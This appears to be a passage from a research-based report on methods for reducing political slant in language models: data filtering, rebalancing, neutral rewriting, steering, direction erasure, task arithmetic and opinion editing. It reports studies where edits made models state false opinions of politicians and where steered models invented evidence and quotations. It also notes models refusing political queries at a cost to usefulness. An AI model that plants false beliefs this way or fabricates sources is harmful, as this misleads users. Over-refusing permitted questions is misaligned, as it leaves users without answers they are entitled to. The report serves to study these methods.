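The Latvian company Tilde removed Russian state propaganda from the training data for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain that they did this because state-controlled media fill the web, and therefore language models, with falsehoods. They first blocked websites on existing blacklists of propaganda outlets, many of which the EU bans, but the remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian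 material. This fits the CSMaP finding that most Chinese documents with official wording came from sites that were neither government nor news sites.

The developers then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The second filter removes text by subject, whatever its stance, so it would delete an exiled journalist's report on the war in Ukraine along with a state broadcaster's. The model would then learn about the war mainly from text in other languages and might pick up the stances common in that text. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and exam questions. These tests can't show whether the filter changed the model's stance or left it with fewer facts about the deleted subjects.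 Comparing the model with a second copy trained without the filter would show both, but training that copy would be expensive.

Filters for harmful text are much more common, and they can change who appears in a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven such filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. Four of the filters gave these results ("post-colonial" refers to people from formerly colonised countries and to minorities such as African Americans):

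| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the classifier removed more mentions of women, partly because the list contains many sexual words. Among Western women, the filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often. The two similarity filters, which developers use to select high-quality text, removed more mentions of men and were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia filter discarded 15% of sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

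Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters with the same purpose can flag different sentences. Another popular classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Filters for political slant would probably differ even more, since people find it harder to agree on what is slanted than on what is abusive. The study doesn't show how much knowledge a model would lose, because Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train models on the filtered text.

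Deleting selected training sentences can work, at least for stereotypes. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences considerably reduced the models' preference for stereotyped statements and slightly lowered their scores on grammar and basic knowledge. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered the scores just as much but didn't reduce stereotyping as much. The reduction in stereotyping therefore came from removing the toxic sentences, and the lower scores came from having less text.

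### Balancing the mix of viewpoints

Developers can also add text instead of deleting it, which worked better than filtering in the experiments on writing about AI. To reduce gender stereotyping, Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that mentioned a man or a woman, which made the corpus 59% larger. The resulting models showed less stereotyping and, with enough training, performed nearly as well as the original. Adding random duplicates instead reduced stereotyping only slightly.

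Political text has no equivalent of changing "he" to "she". If a city lost rental flats after it introduced rent control, reversing the sentence that reports the loss would make it false. A developer therefore needs real documents from the other side, and these may be scarce or of a different kind.

Ceron and colleagues counted roughly two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in web corpora. A developer could balance them by deleting half of the left-leaning documents, which would lose any facts that appeared only there, or by including each right-leaning document twice. In OLMo 2's corpora, however, right-leaning text came more often from blogs and forums, so repeating it would also make the corpus less formal. If an assistant takes its default stances from authors who write like helpful professionals, extra forum posts might hardly affect those stances.

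Equal totals can also hide an imbalance on each issue. If nearly all of a corpus's documents on climate lean left and nearly all of its documents on tax lean right, the corpus could look balanced overall, but a model trained on it might take a firm side on both issues.

### Rewriting documents in neutral language

Rewriting seems to combine the advantages of both approaches, because the document stays in the corpus and only its slanted wording changes. However, no rewriting tool can restore facts that the writer left out. In 2020, Pryzant and colleagues trained an early system on about 180,000 Wikipedia sentences, each paired with an editor's more neutral version. Current tools do more than reword. For example, *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes one that marks the biased parts of a text, explains why it marked them and suggests neutral replacements.

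Rewriting an article to change its tone may also alter its facts. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) told a language model to rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. An expert compared ten rewrites in each tone with their originals. All ten neutral versions preserved the facts, but three of the negative ones did not, mostly because the model had altered quotations.

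Ten articles are too few to show that neutral rewriting is safe. Even if it damaged a fact in a quarter of all articles, a sample of ten would have a 6% chance of containing no errors. A much lower error rate would still damage facts in millions of documents across a training corpus.

Neutral rewriting also preserves false claims and makes them harder to recognise. Llama 3.1 8B identified 22 of the fake articles in one of Tahmasebi and colleagues' test sets. After neutral rewriting, it judged ten of those 22 to be real, compared with four after positive rewriting and two after negative rewriting. A developer who neutralised propaganda before training could remove its hostility while making its false claims look like ordinary reporting.

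In a rare test of how rewriting text affects a model trained on it, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus while keeping the meaning. The trained model performed slightly better than the original, but its stereotyping fell surprisingly little, and much less than when they deleted the sentences. This resembles the top right of the table, where both the knowledge and the attitude remain. They suggest that the text may have taken on Llama's own style and biases. Another possibility is that the rewriting made the stereotypes more polite without removing them. Either problem could affect political text, especially if the model doing the rewriting has a political lean.

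### Steering a model and erasing directions

All these methods, like source labels, have to be in place before training. Changing a finished model is much cheaper. Steering adds a direction to the model's hidden states as it writes, and researchers have used it to reduce political lean. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, found such directions in two 7-billion-parameter models by comparing the hidden states for opposing political statements. They then aligned the directions across languages and subtracted a multiple γ of the result at each step:

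γ = γ_max × (1 − u)

Here u is the model's uncertainty about the next word, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction is largest when the model is confident, on the assumption that confident text is more likely to express a firm stance. After steering, scores on the Political Compass Test moved close to zero in most languages.

This tests whether the attitudes were removed, but not whether the facts were kept. Nadeem and colleagues measured answer quality by length, coherence and variety of words, so an invented unemployment rate would not lower a fluent answer's rating. A score near zero is also as hard to interpret here as it was for base models.

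*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) comes closer to a full test, though it studies social stereotypes. Steering raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 40.5% to 67.3% on questions that tend to elicit stereotypes about age, and from 52.3% to 66.0% on similar questions about disability. The researchers also tested the model on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, and report that steering had little effect on its core abilities. But the model could have lost facts about the groups in question without a broad exam detecting it.

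Erasing a direction is a more drastic change. If h is the hidden state and ω is a direction of length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · ω)ω

so nothing remains along ω. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did this to Llama 3.1 8B with the direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The results were uneven. After "Bernie Sanders represents", the model continued with a plain description of the senator for Vermont. But it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy" and still warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread across the network, occupy more than one direction, or re-emerge in later layers. That would fit the evidence that partisan structure survives post-training.

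Pushing the model along the direction, instead of erasing the direction, led the model to invent evidence. One completion said that the Republican congressman Mo Brooks had claimed Medicare for All would mean a 20–30% tax increase, but Tam could find no source for the statement. Erasing the direction also led the model to invent an opinion article under the name of a real law professor. Small models invent quotations without any steering, so a fair test would count inventions before and after each intervention. It would have to examine free writing, because a model can answer factual questions correctly and still make up figures in an essay.

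Changing one attitude can also affect others. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports that prompts meant to push a model in one political direction moved its economic and social positions together. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen other, untargeted biases. A developer who steers a model towards the centre on taxes should therefore check whether its answers on abortion have changed too.

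### Subtracting what a model learned

A method called task arithmetic changes the model's weights permanently. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced it. A researcher finetunes a copy of a model on unwanted text, such as insults, and subtracts the original weights θ from the copy's weights to get a "task vector" τ. The edited model has the weights

θ′ = θ − λτ

where λ sets the strength. In effect, this moves the model in the opposite direction from the finetuning. The 2022 experiments weakened the unwanted behaviour with little change on unrelated tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a large λ can harm general abilities.

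A copy trained on The Press Democrat's editorial against rent control would learn the editorial's figures as well as its stance, so subtracting τ could weaken both. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) suggests a remedy. Before subtracting a toxicity vector, the researchers removed whatever it had in common with other task vectors. The more vectors they compared it with, the less accuracy the model lost on other tasks.

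To remove a stance, a developer could finetune one copy of the model on slanted articles and another on neutral articles reporting the same facts, then subtract the difference between their task vectors (the weight changes from finetuning) from the model's weights. The facts should largely cancel out. The two sets of articles would have to match closely, or the difference would include facts too.

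### Editing opinions that belong to somebody else

Another group of methods edits individual facts stored in a model. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight editing techniques on 2,178 documented opinions of 261 American public figures. One edit, for example, was meant to make a model say that Donald Trump supports higher taxes on the wealthy. The study tested edits to a model's knowledge of other people's opinions, not to its own default stance. A successful edit makes the model wrong about Trump but needn't change what it says about taxes when nobody mentions him.

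The study is still useful as a warning about side effects. One well-known technique, ROME, finds the layer where a fact seems to be stored and alters that layer's weights. After a ROME edit, Llama 3.1 8B chose the new opinion on 95% of multiple-choice questions, but on only 33% when prompted to analyse the evidence first. An edited Mistral model generated the claim that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, followed by a mention of her support for banning assault weapons.

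The edits also changed the model's answers about other facts. Cao and colleagues scored answers about the same politician's other opinions from 0 to 2, giving at least one point for stating the real opinion. Llama's average fell from 1.73 to 0.08, so it got nearly all of them wrong. A refined version of the technique raised the average only to 0.29, yet left the model's score on a commonsense test unchanged at about 75%. General benchmarks can therefore miss serious damage to closely related facts, which is a reason to test what the model still recalls about the subject whose stance a developer has tried to change.

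### What a model loses by not reading advocacy

A model that had never read advocacy might write weaker arguments, overlook slant in other people's writing, or misrepresent groups whose views appear mainly in campaign material. For instance, a model that had read Russian propaganda might be better at helping a TildeOpen user check whether an article repeats it. These losses are plausible, but the best evidence for them comes from studies of toxic text.

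Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and argued that toxic text can make the finished model less toxic. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan. They then tried to detoxify each model by steering or by preference training. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests:

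| Pretraining text | No detoxifying | Weak steering | Strong steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model that had read 4chan was more toxic at first but much less toxic after either treatment. Li and colleagues think this is because a network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i by its largest similarity to any other concept:

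Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy network, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others. If toxicity is rare, pushing against its direction also disturbs unrelated concepts. More examples give it a more distinct direction, which is easier to suppress.

When more than 10% of the text came from 4chan, steering became less effective again, and strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general text prediction more than the clean model's. Political stance also differs from toxicity because pushing a model away from left-wing advocacy may simply push it towards right-wing advocacy. Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that training on text with an unwanted attitude necessarily leaves the finished assistant with more of it.

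### Is neutrality a coherent target?

The two-way test needs a target, usually neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model could be fully neutral, because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds an argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects can't all be achieved at once. For example, a filter that applies the same rule to every document may still delete far more from one side.

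Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can still pursue it even if perfect neutrality is impossible. But a developer who wants more neutrality still has to decide what to measure.

Suppose a method moves the rent-control model from 70% of answers against and 10% in favour to 40% on each side. If the goal is equal support for both sides, the method succeeds completely. If the goal is not to take sides, the method achieves nothing, because 80% of answers take a side both before and after. If the goal is to reflect economists' scepticism about rent ceilings, the method makes the model worse.

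The case for balance is that reasonable people disagree, and a system that millions consult should let them make up their own minds. An assistant can do this by presenting every reasonable view. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and giving a weak claim equal space can make it look stronger than it is. Refusing to answer avoids taking sides, but in Fisher and colleagues' tests of nine models on 7,314 political queries, refusals scored perfectly for safety but poorly for usefulness.

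Others would rather have developers disclose a lean than try to remove it. A company could publish its model's results on stance tests or attach a note to one-sided answers. Users would still see the model's full answer and could allow for its lean. Disclosure can also cover the training data, as when Tilde explained what it had deleted and why. But Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers tend to reveal less about their filters than they used to. A warning may also fail to protect readers, who can know that an answer is slanted without knowing which facts are missing.

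One argument for leaving the data alone is that every filter depends on somebody's judgement of what is slanted. Another is that the available text may be less reliable on one side than the other, so forcing a balance could add misinformation. Fisher and colleagues also suggest that neutrality could come from a range of models with different leans, much as a city can have several newspapers. But people tend to prefer models that agree with them, so many might only ever consult one side.

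A developer can leave the corpus unchanged and use post-training to change the model's default stances. The model would still know what advocates say and be able to argue as they do. But its defaults would then depend heavily on the few people who choose the example answers, and on the corpus for any issue those examples don't cover.
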